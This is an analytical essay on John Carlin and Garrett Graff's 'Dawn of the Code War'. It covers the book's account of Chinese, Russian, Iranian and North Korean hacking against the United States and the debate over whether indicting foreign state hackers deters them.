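# John P. Carlin's "Dawn of the Code War" (2018): its arguments and reception

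## The book, its authors and the threat it describes

*Dawn of the Code War*, by John P. Carlin and Garrett M. Graff, is a history of foreign hacking against the United States, told largely from inside the Justice Department. Carlin ran the department's National Security Division from 2014 to 2016. Graff is a journalist, a former editor of *Politico* and the founding director of the Aspen Institute's cybersecurity program, which Carlin chaired when the book came out. PublicAffairs published the 464-page hardcover on October 16, 2018, with the subtitle *America's Battle Against Russia, China, and the Rising Global Cyber Threat*.

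Carlin's central claim is that the United States is in the "early stages of a Code War" and that neither its leaders nor its public have fully recognized this (Miller, *New book by former DOJ national security chief Carlin says U.S. is...*, 2018). The name, a play on "Cold War", refers to the continuing online conflict between the United States and hostile states, criminals and terrorists. He defines it as a "complicated, multidimensional, international period of tension" rather than a war in the ordinary sense (quoted in Security Boulevard, *The Dawn of the Code War, or 'The Blurred World War'*, 2019). The United States had one main, known adversary in the Cold War, but now it has many, some of them private individuals. They stay anonymous until someone finds out, and sometimes announces, who carried out an attack, a process called attribution.

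Carlin draws two proposals from this. First, the government should "name and shame" the states or people behind an attack by identifying them publicly, often through an indictment. An indictment is a formal criminal charge by a grand jury, and prosecutors can obtain one against someone abroad who may never be arrested. Naming and shaming is meant to deter attacks by making attackers expect to lose more than they gain. Second, companies should exchange details of threats and breaches with the government (information sharing), and manufacturers should build protection into a product from the start instead of adding it after the first attacks (security by design).

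The first edition of *Dawn of the Code War* has nine chapters, according to its contents page, between a foreword called "Teamp0ison" and an epilogue on how Carlin thinks the Code War can be won. Livelli (2019), in *Book Review*, a piece for the BlackBerry company's blog, also counted nine chapters. Peters, reviewing the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, counted eight central stories, probably leaving out the first chapter as background. That chapter covers the early growth of hacking. The next four are "Byzantine Hades", "Operation Aurora", "Qassam Cyber Fighters", on attacks against Wall Street banks, and "APT 1". The last four are "Slavik", on Russian cybercrime, "The Guardians of Peace", on Sony, "Black Vine", on the theft of federal personnel files, and "Fake News", on the 2016 election. Most of the titles are names that hackers gave themselves or investigators gave them. The order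 is roughly chronological, since by Peters's account each chapter covers a year or two, beginning in 2004, and groups several smaller attacks around one main case.

### Carlin and the National Security Division

Carlin came to the subject as a hacking prosecutor. From about 2004 to 2007 he worked on computer crime in the Justice Department's Computer Hacking and Intellectual Property (CHIP) program, which he later coordinated nationally. He described those years in an April 2019 talk, the Federalist Society's *Book Review* (2019). His cases came from an FBI squad that investigated hacking as crime. A second squad, which dealt with hacking as espionage, worked behind a secure door that Carlin never went through, and he had no access even as national coordinator. Occasionally an agent moved to that squad, and Carlin stopped seeing them.

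Carlin gained access to intelligence on foreign hacking when he became chief of staff to Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI. He recalls watching on a giant screen as foreign states broke into universities, moved from there into large companies and carried the data out of the country. He thought the monitoring was a remarkable feat of intelligence but also a failure, because nobody was stopping the thefts. The practice came from the Cold War, when agencies would watch a spy for years, perhaps feeding him false information, and not interrupt him because he might switch to a method that nobody could detect. Carlin thought this made little sense when the victims were businesses that were losing money and sometimes closing.

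Carlin was able to act on that view at the National Security Division, which Congress created in 2006 as one of the reforms that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before those attacks, criminal investigators and intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew. The new division put the Justice Department's terrorism and espionage lawyers under one head, and its work came to include state-backed hacking. Carlin calls it the department's first new litigating division in about fifty years and says it measured success by preventing attacks rather than convicting terrorists after people had died. He and his colleagues applied the terrorism model to hacking. They trained a group of prosecutors to handle both computer-crime law and classified evidence, and the FBI ordered its field offices to share intelligence with them. This arrangement led to the 2014 charges against five Chinese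 army officers.

### The Ferizi case

Carlin opens the book with Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who founded the group TeaMp0isoN as a teenager. Hussain served a short prison sentence for hacking, left for Syria and became one of the Islamic State's most effective English-language recruiters, working online from Raqqa. Online recruiting like his accounted for much of the division's work at the time. Carlin told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the division brought more than a hundred terrorism prosecutions while he led it, a record, and that almost all had some link to social media. Over 60 percent of the defendants were 25 or younger, and a third were 21 or younger.

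In the opening case, Hussain got the data from Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovan of about twenty who was living in Malaysia. The official account is the U.S. Department of Justice press release *ISIL-Linked Kosovo Hacker Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, which is based on court documents and Ferizi's admissions. On June 13, 2015, Ferizi gained administrator-level access to a server that hosted an American company's website and held the personal details of tens of thousands of customers. He picked out about 1,300 who served in the military or worked for the government and sent their details to Hussain the same day. The two men discussed publishing the details as a hit list.

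The company saw a much smaller problem. As Carlin tells it, the firm was a well-known retailer whose security staff found that somebody had taken some names and addresses through a badly configured server, and they threw the intruder out. The company then received an email in clumsy English from someone who threatened to reveal the breach unless he got $500 in bitcoin. He also wanted to be let back into the system. Carlin thinks most firms would pay such a sum to be rid of the nuisance and others would ignore it, but this one worked with the government.

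On August 11 Hussain posted the list on Twitter in the name of the "Islamic State Hacking Division" and threatened that the caliphate's soldiers would "strike at your necks in your own lands". A US drone strike killed him in Syria thirteen days later. Malaysian authorities detained Ferizi on an American warrant, and he consented to extradition. In June 2016 he pleaded guilty to hacking and to providing material support to a terrorist organization, and in September a judge sentenced him to 20 years. According to Carlin, prosecutors had never combined those two charges in one case.

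Carlin's spoken versions depart from the court record. In them, Hussain talks Ferizi into handing over the stolen data, and the Islamic State then searches it for soldiers and police. Ferizi admitted that he did the sorting himself and understood that the Islamic State would use the names to "hit them hard". That makes him a more willing accomplice than the small-time crook, exploited by a terrorist, whom Carlin describes. The dates also complicate the lesson about the $500 demand, which rests on Carlin's account because the Justice Department's announcement does not mention it. If the demand came after the company had expelled Ferizi, Hussain almost certainly had the list already, and paying could not have recovered it. Carlin instead argued to The Cipher Brief that if the company had paid and kept quiet, investigators would never have found the terrorist at the other end. "Never" seems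 too strong, given that Hussain later published the names on Twitter, but the company's report must have made the list far easier to trace.

Carlin cites the sentence as proof that the government can act effectively, but in December 2020 Judge Leonie Brinkema cut it to time served because of the coronavirus pandemic and ordered Ferizi's deportation, according to Arab News' *US court orders deportation of Daesh hacker over COVID-19 fears* (2020). Federal prosecutors in California then charged him with committing fraud and identity theft in prison, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Convicted Hacker Charged With Fraud And Identity Theft Committed While Incarcerated*. They dropped those charges just before a hearing on whether they had brought them vindictively. Brinkema ordered his immediate release and wrote that officials unhappy with her earlier decision had filed "very weak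 new charges" to get around it, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge: Prosecutors filed weak charges to keep hacker jailed*. These events make the case a less clear-cut success than it was when Carlin wrote.

Carlin treats the case as the model of a blended threat, an attack that mixes actors or aims usually kept apart. Ferizi wanted both $500 and to help the Islamic State. A company looking only at the email would have treated it as petty extortion because, as Carlin puts it, nobody knows who is at the other end of the keyboard. He told The Cipher Brief that he began with Hussain because the case combines propaganda and recruitment through social media, hacking for profit, and the strategic goals of an enemy of the United States. He saw propaganda and recruitment through social media again when North Korea attacked Sony and when Russia interfered in an American election. In the HSToday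 interview *Cyber Bad Actors Must Know in Wild West World That We Will Retaliate*, he called blended threats the thing to watch over the next five years.

### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Most of the book is about states. In Livelli's summary, Carlin describes China as combining ordinary espionage with commercial theft, Russia as combining criminals with government officers, and Iran and North Korea as combining espionage with sabotage and influence operations. The evidence for individual cases is uneven, since some ended in criminal charges or an official accusation and others rest on Carlin's judgment.

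Carlin objects to China's economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign state or its companies, rather than to its spying on other governments. According to Peters, the book's account starts with human agents who took jobs at American firms and walked out with documents, then moves on to hacking. In "Operation Aurora", Chinese hackers allegedly stole source code from Google and other technology companies. In his Federalist Society talk, Carlin illustrated the range of secrets sought with a theft that involved no hacking, that of DuPont's formula for titanium dioxide, a white pigment that he said goes into Oreo cookies. He also recalled that until about 2011 officials could not say in public that China was stealing secrets online, because that was classified. Prosecutors later brought some cases to court, including that of Su Bin, who took part in hacking Boeing.

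The total cost is unknown. Carlin repeats the claim of Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, that the losses are the largest transfer of wealth in human history. Kyriakides (2019), in *Book Review*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, put the losses at hundreds of billions of dollars a year but gave no source for the figure.

By Carlin's own distinction, the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, was traditional espionage on a very large scale. The intruders reached financial, personal and security-clearance files on government employees, a classic target for a spy service. The breach came to light in 2015. Peters, following the book, describes three attacks on different systems, months apart, and says that nobody discovered any of them until three weeks after the last.

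The reviewers differ on who was responsible. Peters calls the attacks "Chinese-attributed". Livelli is more careful. He had reason to know the case, as director of threat intelligence at Cylance, a security firm that features prominently in that chapter. He reports that Carlin names no particular Chinese group but "does insinuate strongly" that the Chinese government was responsible, and that Carlin links the breach to other hacks, including one at the health insurer Anthem. When Livelli wrote, in August 2019, neither the Obama nor the Trump administration had made an official attribution. Carlin's view is therefore an inference. It is well informed, since he was running the National Security Division at the time, but it is less firmly established than the case against the five army officers, in which prosecutors had set out their evidence in a public charge.

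The Russian cases involve hackers who worked both for themselves and for the state. GameOver Zeus was a botnet, a network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers controlled by a single operator. Carlin said in his talk that its owner, who rebuilt it repeatedly, used it to steal from banks, to extort companies by flooding their websites with traffic, and to take compromising pictures of people through their own computers. He added that officials "could see" the same network gathering intelligence in Ukraine shortly before the conflict there. In the Yahoo case, a hacker named Belan broke into the company and made money by sending users of its search engine to a site about erectile dysfunction. According to the charges, as Carlin describes them, Belan also took orders from Russian intelligence, which let him keep his criminal business while he targeted Defense Department officials and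 the Russian state's domestic rivals.

The last chapter covers Russia's operation against the 2016 election. Livelli summarizes it as an alleged campaign of "active measures", a Russian term for covert political interference, that combined hacking with influence and aimed to undermine confidence in the vote. Carlin left office on October 15, 2016, a little over three weeks before election day, so he watched the end of the operation from outside government.

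Iran first appears through the "Qassam Cyber Fighters", the name behind a campaign of distributed denial-of-service attacks on Wall Street banks, in which many computers send traffic to a website at once until it stops responding. Livelli's summary gives the impression that hackers attacked a dam in New York State the same way. Kyriakides more accurately describes the dam attack as an infiltration, in 2013, and treats it as a sign that critical infrastructure was exposed. However, the same review dates to 2018 a hoax in which someone hijacked the Associated Press Twitter account to announce that "then-President Obama" had been hurt, although Obama had left the White House in January 2017.

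The third Iranian case, the attack on the Sands casino company, is less doubtful, since Kyriakides and Peters both date it to 2014. Hackers wrecked some of the company's computers after its chief executive, Sheldon Adelson, made belligerent remarks about Iran, which Carlin recalls as something about a nuclear dust cloud. Carlin blames "Iranian-affiliated" actors. He says hardly anyone remembers the attack because it was merely destructive.

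People do remember North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures later in 2014 over *The Interview*, a comedy in which two television journalists get an interview with Kim Jong-un and the CIA recruits them to assassinate him. For years American officials had rehearsed for a cyberattack by a nuclear-armed rogue state, imagining that it would hit the electrical grid or the water supply. Instead, Carlin opened a briefing for the president in the White House Situation Room by summarizing the film's plot. The hackers destroyed the data on thousands of computers and stole a great deal of intellectual property. They did the most harm by stealing executives' private emails and passing them to outlets that would publish them, after which the mainstream press took up the story.

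Carlin argues that the Sony hack was a national security matter, even though a film studio is not usually considered critical infrastructure, because a foreign dictatorship was trying to punish speech inside the United States. President Obama, by contrast, called it an act of vandalism. Carlin also thinks that journalists unthinkingly carried out part of the attack for North Korea by spreading the stolen emails, and he said in his talk that he wished the country had learned more from the episode at the time. In 2016, the press again reported on stolen emails, this time taken from Democrats by Russian hackers.

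The government first determined that North Korea was responsible, then said so publicly and imposed sanctions. Prosecutors had no criminal charge ready but brought one later. No executive order then allowed sanctions for hacking alone, and officials were lucky to have one written specifically for North Korea's other offenses. The following April, Obama signed a general order that allowed sanctions for cyberattacks, including against companies that profit from stolen information.

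### The "fourth epoch" and the Pearl Harbor comparison

Carlin and Graff say the United States is moving into a "fourth epoch" of cyber threats, in which adversaries will combine physical attacks with online ones. In an interview with Miller, Carlin described an enemy launching a real-world attack and a cyberattack at the same moment, causing more fear and disruption than either would alone. He called this a "blended attack", stretching "blended" to cover a mix of weapons, whereas in the Ferizi case the mix was of motives and people. The two meanings overlap, since Hussain published his list to get people killed in the physical world. Carlin presented the simultaneous strike to Miller as something for defenders to imagine and prepare for, and he did not cite a case in which it had happened.

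He and Graff, however, describe Russia's interference in 2016 as "our first true cyber Pearl Harbor". Taken literally, the comparison is odd. American officials had long used the phrase for a sudden attack that would cripple power stations or banks, whereas the 2016 operation did its damage mainly by stealing and publishing information, much as the Sony hack had. The comparison also fits poorly with Carlin's definition of the Code War as a period of tension. He seems to mean the scale of the shock, but Pearl Harbor put the United States into a world war within a day, whereas Carlin writes that after 2016 there was "no sign" that the hacks had led policymakers in Washington to change course as radically as he thinks security requires.

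## The argument for publicly naming and charging state hackers

The change Carlin wants starts with publicity. Watching Chinese hackers in secret had not stopped the thefts. According to Livelli, Carlin says the Justice Department set out to reverse the government's habit of keeping attacks secret, so that the public would understand the threat and companies could guard against it.

Carlin also makes a legal argument, which he explained in his Federalist Society talk with an analogy to property law. Someone who walks across a neighbor's lawn for long enough can gain a legal right to keep doing it, called an easement, which is why owners put up "No Trespass" signs. Customary international law develops similarly, from what states do and what other states tolerate. Carlin argued that if the United States watched Chinese soldiers steal from private companies and said nothing, it was helping to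 create a rule that allowed this. He called the first indictment of Chinese officers a giant "No Trespass" sign.

The comparison has some support in law. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of American charges against state-linked hackers, cites a draft conclusion by the UN's International Law Commission. Under that conclusion, a state's failure to react to a practice over time can count as evidence that it accepts the practice as law, if it was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. But a public protest from the State Department would also be a reaction, so this argument supports publicity more than prosecution.

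A criminal charge requires much more evidence than officials usually need before they accuse another government. Prosecutors must convince a grand jury or a judge that there is probable cause, and they must be ready to prove the case at trial beyond a reasonable doubt. Hinck and Maurer also see a risk that, once charges become routine, other states will assume Washington tolerates an attack that leads to no charge.

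### How prosecutors built the first case

The charges came out of the new network of prosecutors, which had members in every U.S. attorney's office and access to intelligence files. Carlin wanted people who knew criminal law to read the files and think of ways to use them, though he did not expect most of the material to end up in court.

Carlin told the story of the first case to Stewart Baker, a former official of the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, in *Tomayto, Tomahto*, an early 2019 episode of The Cyberlaw Podcast. The project had no budget. Carlin's division flew in a few prosecutors, put them in what was more or less a supply closet and asked them to see what they could make of the intelligence. Several U.S. attorneys turned the case down for lack of resources. David Hickton, in Pittsburgh, took it, and he had some of the FBI's best cyber agents in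 the same city. The Justice Department's existing computer-crime lawyers taught the national security prosecutors the hacking statutes rather than fighting them over territory.

The intelligence agencies had the most to lose from public charges. Carlin credits two senior officials, Chris Inglis and Rick Ledgett, with agreeing to the charges even though they expected the hackers to become harder to track. He recalls them reasoning that they could see the damage better than anyone and that the existing approach was not working.

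While the investigation was under way, the security company Mandiant published a report that identified the hackers as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Zetter's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be* says the report's writers wanted to force officials to act, because they were alarmed by how much the group was stealing and the government seemed to be doing nothing. Secrecy had hidden both the thefts and the government's response. By Carlin's account, prosecutors already thought they would have a case, and they did not ask Mandiant to wait.

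### The indictment of May 2014

Prosecutors filed the charges on May 1, 2014, and made them public on May 19. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, names five officers of Unit 61398 and six victims: Westinghouse, American subsidiaries of the German company SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the steelworkers' union. The alleged conspiracy ran from 2006 to 2014. Of the 31 counts, one is for economic espionage and one for theft of trade secrets. The other 29 are for conspiracy, breaking into computers, planting harmful code and identity theft, so prosecutors relied mostly on laws they would have used against any hacker.

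In 2010 Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company over the terms, including what technology Westinghouse would hand over. According to the Justice Department, an officer named Sun Kailiang stole confidential designs for the plants' pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing, and later took emails in which Westinghouse executives discussed how to deal with the state-owned company.

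The SolarWorld theft took place in 2012, at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers were selling solar products in America below fair value. Wen Xinyu and at least one other person allegedly took thousands of files on the company's cash flow, costs and production lines, as well as its lawyers' confidential advice on the trade dispute.

Carlin's accounts of both cases are more dramatic than the charges, which are serious on their own. In his talk, he said Westinghouse was about to lease a pipe to its Chinese partner when the army stole the design the night before. He said the Chinese used stolen prices to undercut SolarWorld, drove it into bankruptcy and then stole its legal strategy when it sued. The Justice Department's summary mentions no lease and no bankruptcy, and says only that the SolarWorld files "would have enabled" a Chinese competitor to attack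 the business from several angles. It also places the theft at about the time of the Commerce Department's finding, when the trade dispute was already well advanced, so the theft is unlikely to have started the underpricing.

The hackers' activity picked up at nine in the morning, Beijing time, dropped between noon and one, rose again until six, and fell off at night, on weekends and on Chinese holidays. Carlin calls this circumstantial evidence that the attacks came from China, and it also suggests that hacking was the attackers' day job. But employees of a private Chinese company would keep similar hours, so the pattern could not by itself identify an army unit. The charges against named officers had to rest on other evidence, such as records of who managed the internet domains used in the attacks.

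No court has tested that evidence. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, wrote the day after the announcement that prosecutors would find it very hard to prove the charges at trial without revealing much about how the United States spies on China. Carlin insists that the charges met the normal standard and says he looks forward to the day the officers can defend themselves. But a defendant who does respond can make a case harder for prosecutors. Concord Management, a Russian company charged over the 2016 election, fought its case in an American court. By April 2020 prosecutors had dropped charges against two Russian companies. *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) called this a new challenge to the strategy.

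### Espionage, arrests and diplomacy

Many people asked Carlin in 2014 why the United States was charging Chinese officers with something every state does. He answers that a pipe design and a solar company's costs, both stolen in the case, have no military use, and that no private firm can compete with a rival that has the world's second-largest military stealing for it. Livelli reports that Carlin wants governments to "charge without hypocrisy", which presumably means charging foreign officers only for things one's own spies do not do. American practice has roughly followed that rule. Hinck and Maurer note that by 2020 prosecutors had brought no charges over the theft of federal personnel files, which officials treated as ordinary espionage.

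Critics also said that the accused would never see a courtroom. Carlin answers with the case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada who owned a small aviation company. Canada arrested him in June 2014 at the United States' request, a month after the charges against the five officers. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack American defense contractors. Segal's *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* reports that two hackers directed by Su stole about 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 military transport plane, along with data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. American officials identified the two as Chinese army hackers using intercepted emails that had pictures of their military identity cards attached.

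Carlin found the criticism frustrating because he knew of Su's arrest but could not mention it while the extradition was pending. The arrest was not much of a secret, though, since Su's lawyer was talking to reporters after a bail hearing in Vancouver by July 23, 2014, as a photograph with Segal's article shows. The case is also an awkward example for Carlin's answer about spying, because military aircraft are a classic intelligence target and Segal could not tell whether the Chinese state had directed the thefts. The hackers sounded like freelancers in their emails, which promised Su an advantage for his company as well as progress for China's armed forces.

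The objection still holds for most of the accused, despite one conviction. Hinck and Maurer counted 24 sets of charges against 93 foreign nationals and found that police had arrested only 6 percent of them. The people whose arrests they describe in these cases were all outsiders rather than serving officers, such as Su and Karim Baratov, a hacker who had helped Russian intelligence break into Yahoo. Canada handed over both men. In his talk, Carlin mentioned a Chinese intelligence officer whom American agents had lured to Europe and arrested, and called him the handler in a cyberattack. But according to Hinck and Maurer, the charges against that officer, Yanjun Xu, did not involve hacking.

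Still, charges can matter to people who are never arrested, because they can no longer safely travel to countries that cooperate with the United States. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught and expelled Russian military intelligence officers who had come to spy on the international chemical weapons watchdog. Hinck and Maurer think the expulsion was probably because American prosecutors did not yet have sealed charges ready, although the officers also carried diplomatic passports.

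The diplomatic objection came from within Carlin's own government. According to Livelli's account of the book, National Security Advisor Susan Rice, Secretary of State John Kerry and President Obama each argued that prosecuting Chinese, Iranian or Russian hackers might harm work with those countries on something more valuable, such as climate change or nuclear weapons. Carlin writes that he felt like the "skunk at the garden party". In the podcast he replied that the decision to prosecute belongs to the attorney general, so other departments could help plan for the consequences but had no veto. He added that Obama had himself made intellectual property a priority and kept raising it with Xi Jinping, China's president.

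The charges harmed diplomacy, but less than skeptics had feared. After Su's arrest, China detained two Canadians who ran a coffee shop and, by Carlin's account, offered to exchange them for him. Canada refused. Some American hackers worried that China or Russia would charge them in return, but Hinck and Maurer knew of no such charges against American officials when they wrote. Diplomacy sometimes took priority over prosecution. Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian whom Turkey had arrested and extradited, pleaded guilty to hacking a Vermont engineering company, but Obama conditionally pardoned him during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear program.

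### What an indictment teaches hackers

Mara Hvistendahl raised a different worry in her review for *The Wall Street Journal*. In the extract published by Book Marks, she writes that a detailed indictment can teach hackers to hide their tracks better, even if it reveals no FBI methods. It may also show other hackers how to disguise their attacks as Chinese or Russian ones. She says the book mostly omits such concerns. Carlin knew of the first risk, because Inglis and Ledgett had warned him that the hackers' methods would improve. He argues that the government was already losing too much for the sake of watching them. Accepting that risk is reasonable only if charges reduce the theft.

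Indictments also help companies defend themselves, because published details of a group's tools make its next attack easier to recognize. Naming some operatives can also help investigators find others. After the United States and its allies identified several Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used a car registration list to find 305 people who appeared to be operatives of the same agency. The risk of imitation is harder to judge, because Hvistendahl raises it as a possibility and the extract gives no example.

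She adds that for Vladimir Putin being named is "sometimes a bonus" because it can make an influence operation look like a triumph. Carlin acknowledged this risk when he told Baker that announcing Russia's interference might help it if it wanted to undermine confidence in democracy. However, Russia does not always welcome the attention. It cared enough about investigations into sports doping and the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal to hack the organizations carrying them out. As Hinck and Maurer point out, exposure prompted Russia to respond, but with more hacking.

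Carlin concedes that charges alone "won't solve the problem". He wants them combined with sanctions, diplomacy and covert or military action. The government never tried the full combination against China while he was making this argument. In the podcast he complained that the Treasury still had not used the 2015 sanctions order against Chinese economic espionage, although he thought clients of his who had lost secrets would readily come forward if the thieves faced real consequences.

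### Did the charges deter China?

The charges seemed to work for a time. In September 2015, sixteen months after the indictment, Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The agreement had no legal force and did not cover spying on governments. The G20 group of large economies then adopted the same principle. Security companies, including FireEye, reported a significant drop in Chinese thefts from American firms.

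Carlin attributes the agreement to the army case, Su's arrest and the sanctions order together. But he told Baker that Xi came to negotiate because of China's "absolute belief" that the United States was about to sanction companies that had received stolen secrets. The timing is consistent with this, since *The Washington Post* reported on August 30, 2015, that the administration was developing such sanctions, and the agreement came less than a month later. China also arrested a number of hackers from an American list just before Xi's visit, and The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* attributes those arrests to the same threat. The indictment probably helped by making the accusation public and specific, but the threat of sanctions looks like the more immediate cause.

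The drop in hacking is harder to explain. *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), by the law scholars Goldsmith and Williams, gives two causes as more likely than the agreement. One is that Chinese hackers had become better at hiding, which would mean that some of the drop was in detection rather than theft. The other is that Xi was centralizing power and fighting corruption, which meant cracking down on officers who hacked for their own profit. This second cause may be partly connected to the American campaign. Goldsmith had argued in a 2016 article, cited in *Attribution by Indictment*, that the United States was helping Xi with those reforms by naming Chinese hackers.

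The charges may also have changed who carried out China's commercial hacking. In November 2015 *The Washington Post* reported that China had moved this work from the military to a civilian agency after the indictments. But Mandiant had exposed Unit 61398 before prosecutors did, so it is unknown how much the charges contributed to the move.

The improvement did not last. In March 2016 the head of the NSA told Congress that Chinese hackers were still breaking into American companies. By late 2017 researchers were reporting that thefts of trade secrets had increased again, and some thought the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, had taken over from the army. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men linked to the ministry over a twelve-year campaign against firms that run other companies' computer systems. American officials used the case to accuse China of breaking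 the 2015 agreement, and twelve allied countries issued statements condemning the hacking.

Goldsmith and Williams published their critique a week later and called the strategy a "magnificent failure". They argue that a hacker's inability to travel abroad is a tiny loss to China beside the many billions of dollars it gains. Worse, they say, a government that announces huge losses and then punishes almost nobody shows everyone else that it is defenseless. They compare it to police who respond to billions of dollars' worth of burglaries by proudly charging a few of the burglars and trying almost none. Carlin's best answer is that no law stops every crime, and that prosecutors would have no work if people obeyed every new rule immediately. That is true, but ordinary criminal law deters people because the police catch many offenders.

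The critics' verdict is convincing on deterrence but less so on everything else. They judge the strategy by the public record and admit that they cannot see how it worked together with trade measures or secret operations. Hinck and Maurer agree that charges do not appear to hurt hostile states enough to make them stop. They compare bringing charges to fighting organized crime, a constant effort to reduce the other side's gains, and call it "persistent enforcement".

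Some results of that effort are easy to trace to the charges. American prosecutors could not have had Su or Baratov extradited without charging them. In June 2014, as part of an international operation that took down the GameOver Zeus botnet, they charged the Russian who ran it. The takedown also cut off information that the FBI believed was meant for Russian intelligence.

Later reports give little reason to think further charges deterred China. In 2020 prosecutors charged Chinese hackers over the theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax. Writing for Brookings in *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers*, Williams called the charges a "hopelessly anemic response" and saw no meaningful decline in state-backed theft. Security experts interviewed by TechTarget after another round of charges in 2020 and early 2021 also saw no drop in attacks, although some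 thought the charges hampered the hacking groups and reduced their profits.

Carlin defended the first case in *To Catch a Thief*, a 2025 podcast series by the data-security company Rubrik, much as he had in 2019. He said that the United States had been "creating the international law" by letting China's army hack so noisily. According to Rubrik's summary of the episode, China relied more on a loose network of experts from universities and technology companies after the exposure of Unit 61398, whose hackers were more persistent than skilled. These experts were more talented and harder to notice, and the government could disown them.

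Hacking is also only one of the ways China steals secrets. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a Chinese campaign that still combines hacking with theft by employees and the use of Chinese companies in America to collect secrets. It ranks insiders as the most damaging of the three, so even an accurate count of intrusions would miss much of the theft that Carlin wanted to stop.

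## The argument for company vigilance and safer technology

Carlin expects that there will always be more hackers to prosecute. Early in the book he compares the country to people who live in a straw house with a wolf at the door, and who keep cramming more of their belongings into it instead of looking for a stronger house. Catching this wolf would not make the house any stronger, and "another wolf will always come along", he writes in a passage that both Livelli and Miller quote.

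Carlin argues that the technology people depend on was not built to withstand an attack. In his Federalist Society talk, he said that Americans took only 25 or 30 years to move almost everything they value from paper to digital storage. They then connected it through the internet, whose designers wanted open communication and did not plan for security. People tested whether their systems worked, but not whether they would still work when a criminal or a spy was trying to break them. In the book, Carlin also warns that even without an attack on the power grid, ordinary people who distrust the internet may gradually stop speaking out or doing business there.

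Livelli calls the straw house the book's best analogy and, ironically, the best counterargument to its thesis. Prosecution is a way of catching wolves, and Carlin himself writes that catching one will not fix the problem. By Livelli's account, Carlin replies only in the epilogue, where he argues that a more resilient house is part of the solution but that "we need to chase the wolf away" as well. That is a fair answer, since attackers who face no consequences can keep trying until they succeed, but it does not settle how much effort should go to defense and how much to pursuit. The weak record of criminal charges as a deterrent is a reason to put more into defense. Another is that weak defenses limit how aggressively a country can respond to attackers. In his talk, Carlin said the United States does not simply hack its attackers back because it has moved online farther and faster than most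 of its adversaries and so has more to lose in such an exchange.

In the passages reviewers quote, Carlin argues for stronger defenses in general terms. Most of the specific proposals below come from interviews and talks he gave after the book was published.

### What companies should do

When The Cipher Brief asked Carlin what he would tell someone in about a minute, he said that no product or new employee can keep a system safe. The book says that no internet-connected device is safe from "a determined and advanced adversary". If some attacks are bound to succeed, a company has to decide beforehand which losses it could withstand. It needs to know what data it holds and where, and whether it can accept the risk of keeping the data there. Carlin also wants companies to rehearse, because people can build "muscle memory" for responding to a breach even though nobody can predict its details.

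One of the book's themes, according to Livelli, is that "cybersecurity can't just be an IT problem". Technical staff can explain how an intruder got in, but an executive has to decide whether to pay an extortionist or call the FBI. The book describes how, in 2008, President Bush's chief of staff called his counterpart in the Obama campaign to warn that hackers had broken in, and the campaign paid attention. On The Cyberlaw Podcast, Stewart Baker contrasted this with 2016, when, as he put it, a low-level FBI agent made a couple of calls to the Democratic National Committee and let "the IT guy" put him off. Carlin, who was not involved in those calls, said he also wondered about the early notifications.

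Carlin told his Federalist Society audience that boards of directors were starting to treat hacking like other business risks, and that insurers were moving into the field. But he also told The Cipher Brief that sophisticated clients, including chief executives and directors, had never heard of cases his division thought everybody knew about. This was awkward for Carlin, who wanted to publicize attacks partly so that companies would protect themselves.

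### The government's own defenses

The federal government did not set a good example for companies. In 2015, the year the personnel breach came to light, it ran a 90-day "sprint" to improve its defenses. Peters, citing the book, reports that only 15 of 29 agencies met basic security requirements afterward, and observes that the government was failing the standards it set for industry. He does not say how many agencies met the requirements before the sprint, so it is unclear how much their defenses improved.

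Carlin says this happened because nobody important was paying attention. He told Baker that after the personnel breach the president twice tried to convene his cabinet on the subject, but most secretaries sent subordinates. For the third meeting, Lisa Monaco, the president's homeland security adviser, and the White House chief of staff told the secretaries that they could bring anyone they wanted but had to come themselves. The "basic blocking and tackling" of security, as Carlin calls it, includes finding out where data is stored and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Departments get little money or notice from Congress for this work because they are not building anything new. By early 2019 he worried that the White House had stopped keeping track, because the Trump administration had abolished both of the senior posts responsible.

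The 2015 result fits Carlin's view that security suffers when the people in charge leave it to specialists. It gives less support to his hope that companies will improve if someone explains the danger to them, because almost half the agencies fell short despite a deadline and pressure from the White House.

### Why victims keep quiet

Carlin wants companies to report even small incidents because the victim often cannot tell a small one from a large one, as in the Ferizi case. The government also depends on companies because they run most of the infrastructure and hold much of the evidence. Carlin said in his talk that much of the intelligence from criminal forums comes from private security firms rather than government agencies. He says the government and companies still share information far more slowly than attacks happen.

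Some companies, such as defense contractors, already have to report breaches. According to Carlin, others hesitate because they do not know what will happen to the information. A regulator might use it to investigate their security, or their brand might suffer from news of an attack that would otherwise have stayed private. An audience member who worked on online threats told him that people in that field were very reluctant to hand over even direct evidence of a foreign operation.

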